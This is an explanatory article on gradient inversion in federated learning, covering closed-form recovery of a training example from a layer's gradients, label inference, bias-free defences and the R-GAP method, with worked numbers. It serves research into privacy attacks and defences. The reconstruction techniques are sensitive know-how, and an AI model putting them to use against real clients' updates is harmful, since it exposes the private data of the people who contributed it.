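# Recovering training data from gradients: closed-form solutions for one example, and why they fail for batches

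## Gradients, batches and who gets to see them

Gradient inversion means reconstructing private training data from the gradients computed on it during training. It is mainly a concern in federated learning, where many phones, hospitals or companies train one model together by sending out only gradients or similar updates and keeping their data to themselves. For a single training example, the reconstruction can be exact and require almost no computation, because in a common type of network layer, one division recovers the input. When the gradients of several examples are averaged, that division no longer recovers the individual inputs, and much of the later research studies how much protection averaging actually gives.

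A training example is an input paired with the answer the model should give, such as a photograph, stored as a list of pixel values, and the label "owl". The loss is a number measuring how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient lists, for each of the model's adjustable parameters, how fast the loss changes as that parameter increases. Training repeatedly subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a small number η called the learning rate, from the parameters.

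Training usually handles several examples at once. Write $B$ for the batch size, meaning the number of examples whose gradients the client averages before anyone sees the result, and $\ell_i$ for the loss on example $i$. The batch loss and its gradient are then

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \ell_i, \qquad \nabla\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla \ell_i .$$

If two examples have gradients of 3 and −1 for some parameter, an observer of the batch gradient sees only 1.

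A batch's gradient can have more entries than its images have pixels. A small digit-recognising network with 199,210 parameters has a gradient of 199,210 numbers, while a hundred images of 784 pixels each have only 78,400 pixels in total. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) points out that even with more parameters than pixels, the difficulty of recovering the images still depends on how non-linear the map from data to gradient is, and on how sensitive its inverse is to small errors.

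### Federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Their motivating example was the data on people's phones, such as photos and everything their owners type, including passwords. In each round, a central server sends the current model to a selection of participants, called clients. Each client computes an update on its own data and returns it, and the server combines the updates into the next model.

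Their privacy argument was that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less. But a footnote pointed out that if the model's input is a list of which words occur in a text, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. They considered the sum of many gradients from a dense image network a harder target, "though attacks are still possible".

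What the server receives depends on which of two algorithms the clients run. In federated stochastic gradient descent (FedSGD), each client computes one gradient at the current parameters $\theta_t$ and sends it to the server. McMahan and colleagues had each client use all its local data, so the batch size $B$ was the size of its whole dataset. Later work on attacks mostly assumes a smaller sample. For example, *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) defines FedSGD with one mini-batch per client and writes the client's message as a sum instead of an average. The sum is $B$ times the average, so an attacker who knows $B$ can convert one to the other.

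In federated averaging, or FedAvg, the client takes several training steps on its own and sends the resulting parameters. After $\tau$ local steps the server can compute

$$\frac{\theta_t - \theta^{(\tau)}}{\eta} = g^{(0)} + g^{(1)} + \dots + g^{(\tau-1)},$$

where $g^{(s)}$ is the gradient at the parameters the client had reached after $s$ steps. Only the first of those gradients belongs to parameters the server knows. The number of steps can be large: a client with 600 examples that goes through them 20 times in mini-batches of 50 takes 240. The motive for FedAvg was bandwidth, not privacy. Phones compute quickly and upload slowly, and McMahan and colleagues found that local steps cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. FedSGD is the cleaner case for an attacker, and nearly all the mathematics of gradient inversion starts from it.

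### One fully connected layer

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In a fully connected layer every output depends on every input. Take a layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs, or neurons. It computes

$$z = Wx + b, \qquad a = \varphi(z),$$

where $x$ is the input, $W$ is a matrix of weights with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, $b$ is a vector of $m$ biases, and the activation function $\varphi$ acts on each entry of $z$ separately. For neuron $j$ alone, $z_j = w_j \cdot x + b_j$, with $w_j$ the $j$-th row of $W$. The observed gradient contains $n$ numbers for the weights of that neuron, $\nabla_{w_j}\mathcal{L}$, and one number for its bias, $\nabla_{b_j}\mathcal{L}$. In the first layer of a network $x$ is the data itself. In a deeper layer it is the output of the layer before, so an attacker who recovers it has an intermediate representation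 and still has to work back to the data.

The quantity that ties gradients to inputs is the error signal, the derivative of the loss with respect to a neuron's value before its activation function:

$$\delta_{ij} = \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial z_{ij}} .$$

There is one such number for each example $i$ and neuron $j$, and the client never sends them individually. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) calls it the sensitivity, while *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) calls it the backpropagated signal. For batches, both papers include the factor $1/B$ in this number, whereas the definition above keeps that factor separate.

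The most important activation function for this subject is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\varphi(z) = \max(z, 0)$. When $z_{ij}$ is negative, the neuron outputs zero, and a slight change in $z_{ij}$ doesn't affect the loss. The error signal $\delta_{ij}$ is therefore zero, and example $i$ contributes nothing to the gradient of neuron $j$. In a freshly initialised network, roughly half of all error signals in a ReLU layer are zero, according to *SPEAR* (Dimitrov et al., 2024), whose attack depends on those zeros.

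The last layer of a classification network produces one score $u_k$ for each class. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, $p_k = e^{u_k} / \sum_l e^{u_l}$, and the cross-entropy loss is $\ell = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. The error signal is then $p_k$ for each wrong class and $p_y - 1$ for the correct one. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three classes and the second is correct. The loss is about 1.61 and the error signals are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1. Only the correct class has a negative error signal, so the gradient from a single example reveals its label.

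### Who the attacker is, and what the attacker knows

In most of this literature, the attacker is the server or whoever runs it. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) also considers training without a central server, where participants pass gradients to their neighbours and any participant could be the attacker.

An honest-but-curious, or passive, server follows the training protocol and only analyses what it receives. Geiping and colleagues let it store and process each user's updates separately, but it may not change the model to suit the attack or send out parameters that are not the real state of training. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes this as the assumption underlying most deployed federated systems. A client cannot detect such an attack because the exchange looks normal.

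An active server alters the model it sends out so that the returned gradients reveal more. Geiping and colleagues regard the attack as near-trivial once the server can do this, so results for the two settings should be kept separate. Active attacks also differ in what they let the server change. Early ones inserted extra layers, which clients can easily spot because participants agree on the architecture in advance. *No More Guessing* (2026) allows changes to the parameters but not to the architecture, and assumes that clients apply the parameters they receive without checking them. That last assumption is questionable, because Carletti and colleagues found that clients could detect four recent active attacks, some of which their inventors had presented as stealthy, by looking for improbable weight patterns and odd behaviour in the loss and gradients.

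The server knows the architecture and weights because it sent them, and the gradient because the client returned it. *GUIDE* (2025) assumes that the server also knows the learning rate, the batch size and the number of local steps, and has public data resembling the client's where such data exist. Many authors also treat the labels as known. The server can often infer the batch size $B$ even if nobody discloses it. Bouros and Liavas note that, without noise and under suitable conditions, $B$ equals the rank (the number of linearly independent rows) of a fully connected layer's weight gradient. When noise hides the rank, a guess may be enough. In their experiments, a moderate overestimate of $B$ generally preserved or improved the reconstructions, although they scored only the best $B$ images and so assumed an attacker who can recognise and discard the bad ones.

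An honest server's weights are random only in the first round. Zhu and colleagues ran all their experiments on randomly initialised networks, and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi evaluated their passive attack the same way. Such results are direct evidence about the start of training, but much weaker evidence about later rounds.

### Two neighbouring attacks

Model inversion starts from a finished model's outputs or weights rather than an update. The US standards agency NIST (2025) says it reconstructs representatives of a class, which resemble the training images in content, but cannot directly reconstruct the images themselves. However, NIST also cites work that did recover training examples from the parameters of simple classifiers. A finished model reflects the combined influence of every example over the whole of training, while a FedSGD gradient comes from $B$ examples at parameters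 the attacker knows exactly.

In membership inference, an attacker who already holds a particular record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. The answer alone can be damaging if the data come from a study of patients with a rare disease. Gradient inversion doesn't require a candidate record.

### Exact and approximate reconstruction

A reconstruction is exact if it returns the original numbers, apart from rounding error. For a batch, exact recovery means recovering the examples in any order, because an average doesn't depend on their order. An approximate reconstruction returns something close to the original, and has to be reported with a measure of how close it is.

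The simplest measure is the mean squared error (MSE): take the difference between original and reconstruction at each pixel, square it, and average. Zhu and colleagues reported errors below 0.03 for their method and above 0.2 for an earlier one, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\mathrm{MAX}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

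where MAX is the largest possible pixel value. Higher is closer. On a scale from 0 to 1, an MSE of 0.2 is about 7 dB and an MSE of 0.03 about 15 dB. At 20 dB the typical pixel is off by a tenth of the full range, at 40 dB by a hundredth. Exact recovery would give an infinite PSNR.

Neither number measures privacy. A picture shifted sideways by a few pixels scores badly but exposes its subject just as well. Geiping and colleagues found that their reconstructions from a trained network looked better than those from an untrained one, despite a lower average score (13.95 dB versus 19.83 dB). Averages over a batch can also mislead, because one recognisable face among a hundred grey smears hardly changes the mean.

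### From one example to whole batches

In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017) warned that local data may leak to an honest-but-curious server and proposed encrypting the gradients. They observed that dividing a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient returns the input when the batch contains one example ($B = 1$). Geiping and colleagues credit them with the first discussion of recovering images from a neural network's gradients.

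In 2019, Zhu and colleagues replaced the division with a search, adjusting dummy data until its gradient matched the observed one. This worked on convolutional networks and on batches of up to eight images. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues extended the search to deep, trained networks and to photographs of realistic size. They also recovered several recognisable images from a gradient averaged over a batch of 100.

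These batch reconstructions were approximate, and researchers widely assumed that exact recovery was possible only for $B = 1$. In 2024, *SPEAR* disproved this for fully connected ReLU networks. It showed that an honest-but-curious attacker can exactly recover whole batches of up to about 25 images, in around a minute per batch.

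## Recovering one example from a fully connected layer

With a single example, the weight gradient of a fully connected layer contains nothing but the layer's input, multiplied by a different number for each neuron. The weights and bias of neuron $j$ affect the loss only through $z_j = w_j \cdot x + b_j$. With $B = 1$ the index for the example can go, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{w_j}\ell = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j}\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial w_j} = \delta_j\, x^{\top}, \qquad \nabla_{b_j}\ell = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j}\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial b_j} = \delta_j .$$

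The bias gradient is the error signal itself, because raising the bias by some amount raises $z_j$ by the same amount. Dividing one by the other gives the ratio formula:

$$x^{\top} = \frac{\nabla_{w_j}\ell}{\nabla_{b_j}\ell} \qquad \text{for any neuron } j \text{ with } \nabla_{b_j}\ell \neq 0 .$$

Phong and colleagues proved this for a single neuron and for a linear layer, and later authors often call it the bias attack.

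Take a layer with three inputs and two neurons, the input $x = (0.2, 0.8, 0.5)$ and the error signals $\delta = (0.5, -0.25)$. The client sends

$$\nabla_W \ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0.10 & 0.40 & 0.25 \\ -0.05 & -0.20 & -0.125 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \nabla_b \ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ -0.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Dividing the first row by 0.5 gives (0.2, 0.8, 0.5), and dividing the second row by −0.25 gives the same vector. The eight numbers the server received depend on only five unknowns.

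Zhu and Blaschko (2020) suggest in *R-GAP* averaging these copies of the input when the gradient is noisy. But the copies aren't equally reliable. If every weight gradient in the example were 0.01 too large, the first row would give (0.22, 0.82, 0.52) and the second (0.16, 0.76, 0.46). For a neuron with an error signal of 0.001, every entry would be off by 10. Bouros and Liavas, who use the same ratios in an attack on batches, discard rows whose bias gradient is smaller than $10^{-8}$ and weight the others by the square of the bias gradient. For a single example, that weighting gives the least-squares estimate of $x$ if the noise is only in the weight gradients.

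The label, the loss function and the later layers affect this layer's gradient only through $\delta_j$. Because $\delta_j$ cancels in the division, the calculation is the same however many layers follow.

### What the division requires

The division recovers the input only when the gradient comes from one example. For a batch, it generally returns a mixture of the inputs. More precisely, the requirement is that the layer processes only one distinct input. If a network applies the same fully connected layer to each word of a sentence, the gradient sums one contribution per word, so a single sentence behaves like a batch. But the division in the first layer still recovers a photograph from a batch of two identical copies, since $(\delta_1 + \delta_2)\,x$ divided by $\delta_1 + \delta_2$ is $x$.

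The formula requires at least one neuron with a non-zero error signal. If the layer uses ReLU and every neuron is inactive, both gradients are zero and the formula gives 0/0. This is rare unless the layer is very small. With zero biases and random weights drawn symmetrically around zero, each neuron is inactive for a given input with probability one half, so all $m$ are inactive with probability $2^{-m}$. This probability is about one in a thousand for ten neurons and negligible for a thousand. *Combining Variational Modeling with Partial Gradient Perturbation to Prevent Deep Gradient Leakage* (Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which at least one entry of the error signal seems always to have been non-zero.

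Recovery is harder when the model already fits the example perfectly. Some loss functions, such as the hinge loss, are exactly zero once the model classifies an example correctly by a set margin. The gradient is then zero too, so an attacker can't tell one such example from another. Cross-entropy only approaches zero, because softmax never assigns a probability of exactly 1 unless the computer rounds it. Geiping and colleagues found that gradients are much smaller in a trained network but, in practice, rarely zero. The ratio formula still works on small gradients. If both error signals in the example above were a million times smaller, the two divisions would still return (0.2, 0.8, 0.5). Geiping and colleagues also describe how an active server can make the gradient larger by swapping two rows of the final layer's weights and biases, so that the client in effect trains on the wrong label.

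The server also needs the raw gradient, or a version of it that preserves the ratio. Multiplying the whole gradient by a secret factor doesn't help the client, because the factor cancels in the ratio. Rescaling each entry separately does help. Adam, a popular training algorithm, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of that parameter's gradient size, which on the first step reduces every entry to roughly its sign. If the client in the example sent that step instead of the gradient, the server would recover (1, 1, 1) and learn only that all three inputs are positive.

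### Working back through earlier layers

Proposition 3.1 of Geiping and colleagues shows how to get from a deeper layer's input back to the data when all the earlier layers are fully connected. Suppose a network contains a fully connected layer with a bias, preceded only by fully connected layers, with or without biases. If the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output has at least one non-zero entry for each of these layers, then the gradients determine the network's input uniquely.

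The proof starts at the biased layer and works backwards. Let $h$ be that layer's input, $W$ its weights and $\delta$ its error signals. The ratio formula gives $h$, and the bias gradient gives all of $\delta$. Now let the layer before it compute $h = \varphi(Vu)$, with weights $V$, no bias and an unknown input $u$. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to $h$ is $W^{\top}\delta$, and the error signals of the earlier layer are

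$$\varepsilon = (W^{\top}\delta) \odot \varphi'(Vu),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The server knows $W$ and $\delta$. For ReLU, $\varphi'$ is 1 where $h$ is positive and 0 elsewhere, so the server can read it off the recovered $h$. That gives $\varepsilon$ without any bias. Since the earlier layer's weight gradient is $\nabla_V \ell = \varepsilon u^{\top}$, dividing a row by its error signal gives $u$. The server repeats this for each layer until it reaches the data.

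To see it in numbers, let the recovered (0.2, 0.8, 0.5) be the output of an earlier layer with three ReLU neurons, and let the biased layer's weights be

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{\top}\delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

All three outputs are positive, so the earlier error signals are also (0, −1, 1). If that layer's input was $u = (0.6, 0.1)$, its weight gradient has the rows (0, 0), (−0.6, −0.1) and (0.6, 0.1). The first row contains no information about $u$, but dividing either of the others by its error signal gives $u$.

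The published condition is slightly too weak for ReLU networks. It concerns the derivative with respect to a layer's output after the activation function, which can be non-zero even for an inactive neuron. If the first output above had been 0 and its derivative 0.3, the neuron's error signal would be zero, and so would its entire row of the weight gradient. Dividing that row by 0.3 would incorrectly give an input of all zeros. The proof holds if at least one *active* neuron in each layer has a non-zero derivative. The server can check this because it has already recovered the outputs.

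The backward step also works for other activation functions. Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* that the attacker can compute the derivative of most common activation functions from their output. If a neuron outputs $a$, the derivative is $a(1-a)$ for a sigmoid and $1 - a^2$ for a hyperbolic tangent. The attacker therefore never has to invert the activation function, which would be impossible for ReLU wherever the output is zero.

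### When other kinds of layer come first

Most image classifiers begin with convolutional layers, which have to be inverted in a different way, and end with one or more fully connected layers. In such a network, the division recovers only the input to the first fully connected layer, which is a list of features that the earlier layers computed from the image.

Someone who holds the gradient can compute the features that feed the final layer, which is still a serious leak. Researchers had already tried to reconstruct images from a network's internal features alone, and Geiping and colleagues note that this can reveal details such as the overall composition and dominant colours. Someone with the gradient also has the gradients of all the other layers, so reconstructing the image can only be easier.

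The proposition also explains why an active server can easily recover an image. The server can put a fully connected layer at the front of the network or connect the input directly to the last layer. The image then reaches that layer intact, and one division recovers it. In some networks, the server can get the image to such a layer intact without changing the architecture, by setting the convolutional weights so that each layer passes the image on unchanged, although Geiping and colleagues think a client could probably detect such weights.

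### Reading the label

For a classifier with softmax and cross-entropy, the last layer's error signals are $\delta_k = p_k - y_k$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and $y_k$ is the weight the label puts on that class. If the last layer has a bias, the server can recover the label by using the ratio formula to get the layer's input $h$, computing $p$ from $h$ and the known weights, and then computing $y = p - \delta$.

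Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, found a rule that requires only the weight gradients. It applies to one-hot labels, which put a weight of 1 on the correct class and 0 on all others. Row $k$ of the last layer's weight gradient is $g_k = \delta_k h^{\top}$, so for two classes $k$ and $l$

$$g_k \cdot g_l = \delta_k\, \delta_l\, \lVert h \rVert^2 .$$

Only the correct class has a negative error signal, so its row has a negative dot product with every other row, while the other rows have positive dot products with each other. With the earlier example's error signals of 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1 and $h = (1, 2)$, the rows are (0.7, 1.4), (−0.8, −1.6) and (0.1, 0.2). The second row's dot products with the first and third are −2.8 and −0.4, while the first and third rows have a dot product of 0.35, so the second class is the label. If $h$ has no negative entries, as after a ReLU or sigmoid, the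 server can skip the dot products and look for the row with negative numbers.

Zhao and colleagues tested the rule on a small, randomly initialised convolutional network, with 1,000 runs on each of three image collections, and it found the right label every time. The search of Zhu, Liu and Han, which adjusts the label along with the image, found it in 89.9% of runs on handwritten digits, 83.3% on small photographs in 100 classes and 79.1% on faces of 5,749 people. The rule needs a separate gradient for each example.

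Wang, Liang and He (2024), in *Towards Eliminating Hard Label Constraints in Gradient Inversion Attacks*, found that the rule sometimes fails even for single examples with one-hot labels. On ResNet-50, a deep convolutional network, it identified 95.6% of labels for a set of flower photographs and 99.9% for ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The failures occur when an untrained model assigns almost all the probability to a wrong class. The error signals are then 1 for the wrong class, −1 for the correct one and 0 for the rest, so the gradient has two non-zero rows that are exact opposites, and the products cannot distinguish the correct class from the wrong one. A bias gradient would identify the correct class, because its sign depends only on the error signal. Wang and colleagues say that such predictions disappear after a few passes through the training data.

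Soft labels are a more common obstacle. Label smoothing moves a little weight from the correct class to the others, and mixup blends two images and their labels. Developers use both techniques to improve models rather than to protect privacy, but both break the sign rule. Suppose the smoothed label is (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) and the model's probabilities are (0.01, 0.91, 0.08). The error signals are −0.04, 0.01 and 0.03, so the rule picks the first class instead of the second.

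Wang and colleagues' method works without a bias. Any non-zero row $g_r$ of the last layer's weight gradient is a multiple of the layer's input $h$, so $h = \lambda g_r^{\top}$, where the scalar $\lambda = 1/(p_r - y_r)$ is unknown. For each candidate $\lambda$, the server computes $h$, passes it through the last layer to get probabilities, and subtracts the error signals implied by $\lambda$ from those probabilities to get a candidate label.

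To choose among the candidates, the server needs some knowledge of what labels look like. Wang and colleagues prove that the entries of every candidate label add up to 1, so checking the sum excludes nothing. Requiring that no entry be negative helps, but in one of their examples every $\lambda$ between about −2.00 and −1.33 passed. They therefore use the fact that all the entries of a smoothed label except the largest are equal, and the server looks for the $\lambda$ that makes those entries as equal as possible. For mixup, it ignores the two largest entries and does the same with the rest.

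This is a search, but over one number instead of thousands of pixels. On ResNet-50, it recovered between 97.6% and 100% of soft labels, depending on the data and the type of label. The worst result in wider tests was 88.3%, for mixup labels on an untrained network.

### Deleting the biases

The ratio formula divides by a bias gradient, so an obvious defence is to build networks without biases. Zhu and Blaschko agree that this prevents the simple division. Scheliga and colleagues proposed removing the biases from all fully connected layers and tested the effect on accuracy. They trained a network of fully connected layers with 1,024 neurons each on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy was 59.91% with biases and 59.98% without. When they added PRECODE, a defensive module that passes the features through a randomised bottleneck, accuracy was 59.80%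 with biases and 59.67% without.

So the biases contributed essentially nothing to this network's accuracy. That may be partly because the network used batch normalisation, which subtracts the mean of each neuron's values and then adds a learned shift. If this step comes directly after the weights, as it usually does, the subtraction cancels any bias and the shift replaces it. Networks without batch normalisation could lose more accuracy.

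The evidence on privacy is weaker. Scheliga and colleagues reported that search-based attacks worked equally well with and without biases, but didn't try an algebraic attack on the bias-free network. *Privacy Preserving Federated Learning with Convolutional Variational Bottlenecks* (2023) repeats the proposal and expects it "to entirely mitigate this problem".

It doesn't, because the bias gradient is only the most convenient source of the error signal. The proof of Proposition 3.1 already computes error signals for layers without biases, using the layers after them. Chen and Campbell (2022), in *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching*, state this as a general lemma: for a neuron with output $a_k = \varphi(z_k)$,

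$$x^{\top} = \nabla_{w_k}\ell \,\Big/ \left( \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_k}\, \varphi'(z_k) \right),$$

provided that neither factor in the denominator is zero. Their version for layers with biases asks for a bias that is itself non-zero, which is more than necessary. Many networks start training with all biases at zero, and the division works there too, because only the bias's gradient has to be non-zero.

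If no layer has a bias, the attacker still needs a first error signal, at the end of the network. For classifiers with two classes, Zhu and Blaschko get it from the weights. Let the last layer compute one score, $s = w \cdot h$, let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, and let the loss be $\ell = \log(1 + e^{-\mu})$ with $\mu = ys$. Multiplying the last layer's gradient by its weights gives

$$\nabla_w \ell \cdot w = \mu\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \mu} = \frac{-\mu}{1 + e^{\mu}} .$$

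The server knows the left side, so it can solve for $\mu$ and compute the error signal from it. If the model misclassified the example, there is exactly one solution. If the model classified it correctly, there are usually two. For example, a value of −0.238 fits both $\mu = 2$ and $\mu \approx 0.74$. The second solution corresponds to a different input with exactly the same gradient, which Zhu and Blaschko call twin data. In a ReLU network without biases, this ambiguity does little to protect the example. Multiplying the input by a positive constant multiplies every later value by the same constant, so if the true $\mu$ is 2, the twin is the true input multiplied by about 0.37. For an image, that is a darker copy of the same picture.

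With more than two classes, the number $\lambda$ that Wang and colleagues search for serves the same purpose. It determines the last layer's input and all its error signals, and the server then works backwards by division. They tested this on a four-layer fully connected network without biases, using 100 images with smoothed labels and 100 mixup images. The reconstructions averaged 51.3 dB and 66.8 dB, respectively. At 51.3 dB, the typical pixel is off by about 0.3% of the full range, less than one brightness step in an 8-bit image.

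## Recovering one example from a convolutional network

A convolutional layer uses the same few weights across the whole image. It slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel or filter, over the image and computes one output at each position. Let $x_p$ be the patch of pixels under the filter at position $p$, written as a list, and let $w$ and $b$ be the filter's weights and bias. The output before the activation function is $z_p = w \cdot x_p + b$. Because every position shares $w$ and $b$, their gradients are sums over all positions:

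$$\nabla_w \ell = \sum_p \delta_p\, x_p^{\top}, \qquad \nabla_b \ell = \sum_p \delta_p ,$$

where $\delta_p$ is the error signal at position $p$. A single image therefore behaves like a batch of patches, and the ratio formula returns a mixture of them.

A 3 × 3 image of a white diagonal on black has the rows (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). A 2 × 2 filter at its four positions covers the patches (0, 0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0). If the error signals are 0.4, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1, the weight gradient is (0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 0.4) and the bias gradient is 0.4. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (0.25, −0.25, −0.25, 1), which matches none of the patches and contains negative brightness values.

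### Two kinds of equation

An attacker who knew the error signals would still get four linear equations for the nine pixels from the weight gradient. Zhu and Blaschko call these gradient constraints, and a layer has one for each weight. An attacker who also knew the outputs $z_p$ would have one more linear equation for each output, $w \cdot x_p + b = z_p$, which they call a weight constraint. In the small example, one filter provides eight equations, too few for nine unknowns, and two filters provide sixteen.

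In the first layer of a real network, most of the equations come from the outputs. One network that Chen and Campbell tested takes a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers, and applies six 3 × 3 filters at every position. That gives 162 gradient constraints and 5,400 weight constraints. Another applies six 4 × 4 filters but moves them two pixels at a time, which gives 288 gradient constraints and 1,350 weight constraints. Together, these are about half the equations needed to determine the image.

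### Solving the network backwards

The attacker doesn't receive the error signals or the outputs. R-GAP, short for "recursive gradient attack on privacy", computes them by starting at the end of the network. Zhu and Blaschko derive it for one image and a classifier with two classes, labelled 1 and −1:

1. Find $\mu$, the network's score multiplied by the label, from the product of the last layer's weights and gradient, as in a fully connected network without biases. If the last layer's inputs are all positive, the sign of its gradient gives the label. The attacker now has the score and its error signal.
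2. Divide the last layer's weight gradient by that error signal. The result is the last layer's input, which is also the output of the layer before.
3. For that earlier layer, invert the activation function to get $z$ from the output, and compute the error signals with the chain rule.
4. Solve the weight and gradient constraints together for the layer's input $x$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} A \\ D \end{pmatrix} x = \begin{pmatrix} z \\ \nabla_w \ell \end{pmatrix}.$$

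5. Treat $x$ as the output of the layer before it, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until $x$ is the image.

The matrix $A$ has one row per output, filled with the filter's weights and zeros. The matrix $D$ has one row per weight, filled with error signals and zeros. If the layer has biases, the attacker first subtracts them from $z$.

Step 4 has a unique solution only if the stacked matrix has as many independent rows as $x$ has entries. A fully connected layer meets this rank condition with gradient constraints alone, as long as one error signal is non-zero. A convolutional layer may not meet it at all. When it doesn't, R-GAP uses the pseudoinverse, which picks the solution with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit the equations best. This solution is not guaranteed to be the true input.

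### Why the architecture matters more than the number of parameters

Because the rank condition depends mostly on the sizes of the layers, someone can check a network's design before any training takes place. Zhu and Blaschko propose a rank analysis index for each layer $i$:

$$\text{RA-}i = |x_i| - |W_i| - |z_i| - |V_i| ,$$

which is the number of unknowns minus the numbers of gradient, weight and "virtual" constraints. Virtual constraints come from earlier layers. For example, a layer that turns 3,072 inputs into 3,600 outputs can't produce every possible list of 3,600 numbers. Its outputs satisfy 528 additional equations, which restrict the input of the next layer. A positive index means that there are too few equations for full recovery, and the layer with the largest index determines the score of the whole network.

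They compared the index with the error of gradient matching, the search method of Zhu, Liu and Han, on five small networks and CIFAR-10 images:

| First layer | Second layer | Weights in the network | Index | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 filters, 4 × 4 | none | 3,556 | −484 | 0.0000000042 |
| 3 filters, 4 × 4 | none | 2,667 | 405 | 0.056 |
| 3 filters, 4 × 4 | 500 fully connected neurons | 1.26 million | 405 | 0.063 |
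| 4 filters, 3 × 3 | 4 filters, 3 × 3 | 3,388 | −208 | 0.00027 |
| 4 filters, 5 × 5 | 4 filters, 4 × 4 | 3,056 | 316 | 0.013 |

(Each network also has a final output layer.) Going from three filters to four made recovery essentially exact, but adding more than a million weights after the three filters didn't help the attacker.

The later layers depend on the image only through the first layer's outputs, so two images that produce the same outputs also produce the same error signals in every layer. If they also satisfy the same gradient constraints, their gradients are identical throughout the network. With three filters, there are 2,667 equations for 3,072 unknowns, so the image can change in at least 405 independent directions without changing any entry of the gradient. No attack can distinguish these images using the gradient alone, although knowledge of what images look like may help.

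The index is only a count, and some of the equations it counts are redundant. Chen and Campbell therefore compute the actual rank. For the layer with six 4 × 4 filters, they find 1,602 independent equations instead of 1,638. The difference of 36 is no accident. Ignoring biases, for any two filters $a$ and $b$,

$$w_b \cdot \nabla_{w_a}\ell = \sum_p \delta_{a,p}\,(w_b \cdot x_p) = \sum_p \delta_{a,p}\, z_{b,p} ,$$

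so a combination of the gradient constraints of filter $a$ equals a combination of the weight constraints of filter $b$. That makes one equation redundant for each of the 6 × 6 ordered pairs, counting each filter paired with itself.

Chen and Campbell's measure adds up the missing equations over all convolutional layers, giving more weight to layers near the image, and leaves out virtual constraints. For two networks with a perfect score of 0, R-GAP recovered the images with an error of 0.0000. But the network with a score of −6,211, which should have been the safest, leaked more than most of the others, probably because the measure omits virtual constraints. That network's second layer lacks 9,316 equations, but its first layer expands the image from 3,072 numbers to 12,544, which provides 9,472 virtual constraints. They averaged each error over only two images, so this evidence is suggestive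 at best.

Zhu and Blaschko also used the index to design a defence. ResNet-18 is a deep network with skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. According to the index, the skip connection around the third block was critical and the one around the eighth was not. Cutting the connection around the third block nearly tripled the error of the attack by Geiping and colleagues, while cutting the one around the eighth made little difference. Neither cut reduced the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

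In the deeper ResNet-101, cutting the third block's skip connection raised the error from 0.96 to 1.8 and lowered accuracy from 91.04% to 90.36%, but left the index at about −14,000. A negative index is supposed to mean that full recovery is possible, yet the attack did badly even on the unmodified network. The index can show that recovery is impossible, but it poorly predicts how well a particular attack will do on a deep network.

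### How errors accumulate

R-GAP uses each layer's solution to set up the equations for the layer before it, so an error near the output affects the solutions for all earlier layers. Zhu and Blaschko tested R-GAP on CNN6, a randomly initialised network with six convolutional layers and leaky ReLU, which can be inverted because it multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. Every layer of CNN6 meets the rank condition. They also tested a variant, CNN6-d, which has 20 filters instead of 36 in its second layer and meets the condition only with virtual constraints. They gave gradient matching the correct label.

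On CNN6, R-GAP was orders of magnitude faster than gradient matching and more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.010 on CIFAR-10 against 0.050. On CNN6-d, R-GAP's error rose to 1.4, while that of gradient matching was 0.053. Virtual constraints are non-linear unless the activation function is linear, so R-GAP can't include them in its linear system. Gradient matching satisfies them automatically because it passes every candidate image through the entire network.

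An attacker can run both methods and keep the better image without knowing the original. Bad reconstructions contain a lot of speckled noise, so Zhu and Blaschko compared each image with a slightly blurred copy of itself and kept the image that differed less from its copy. This reduced the error on CNN6 to 0.0069.

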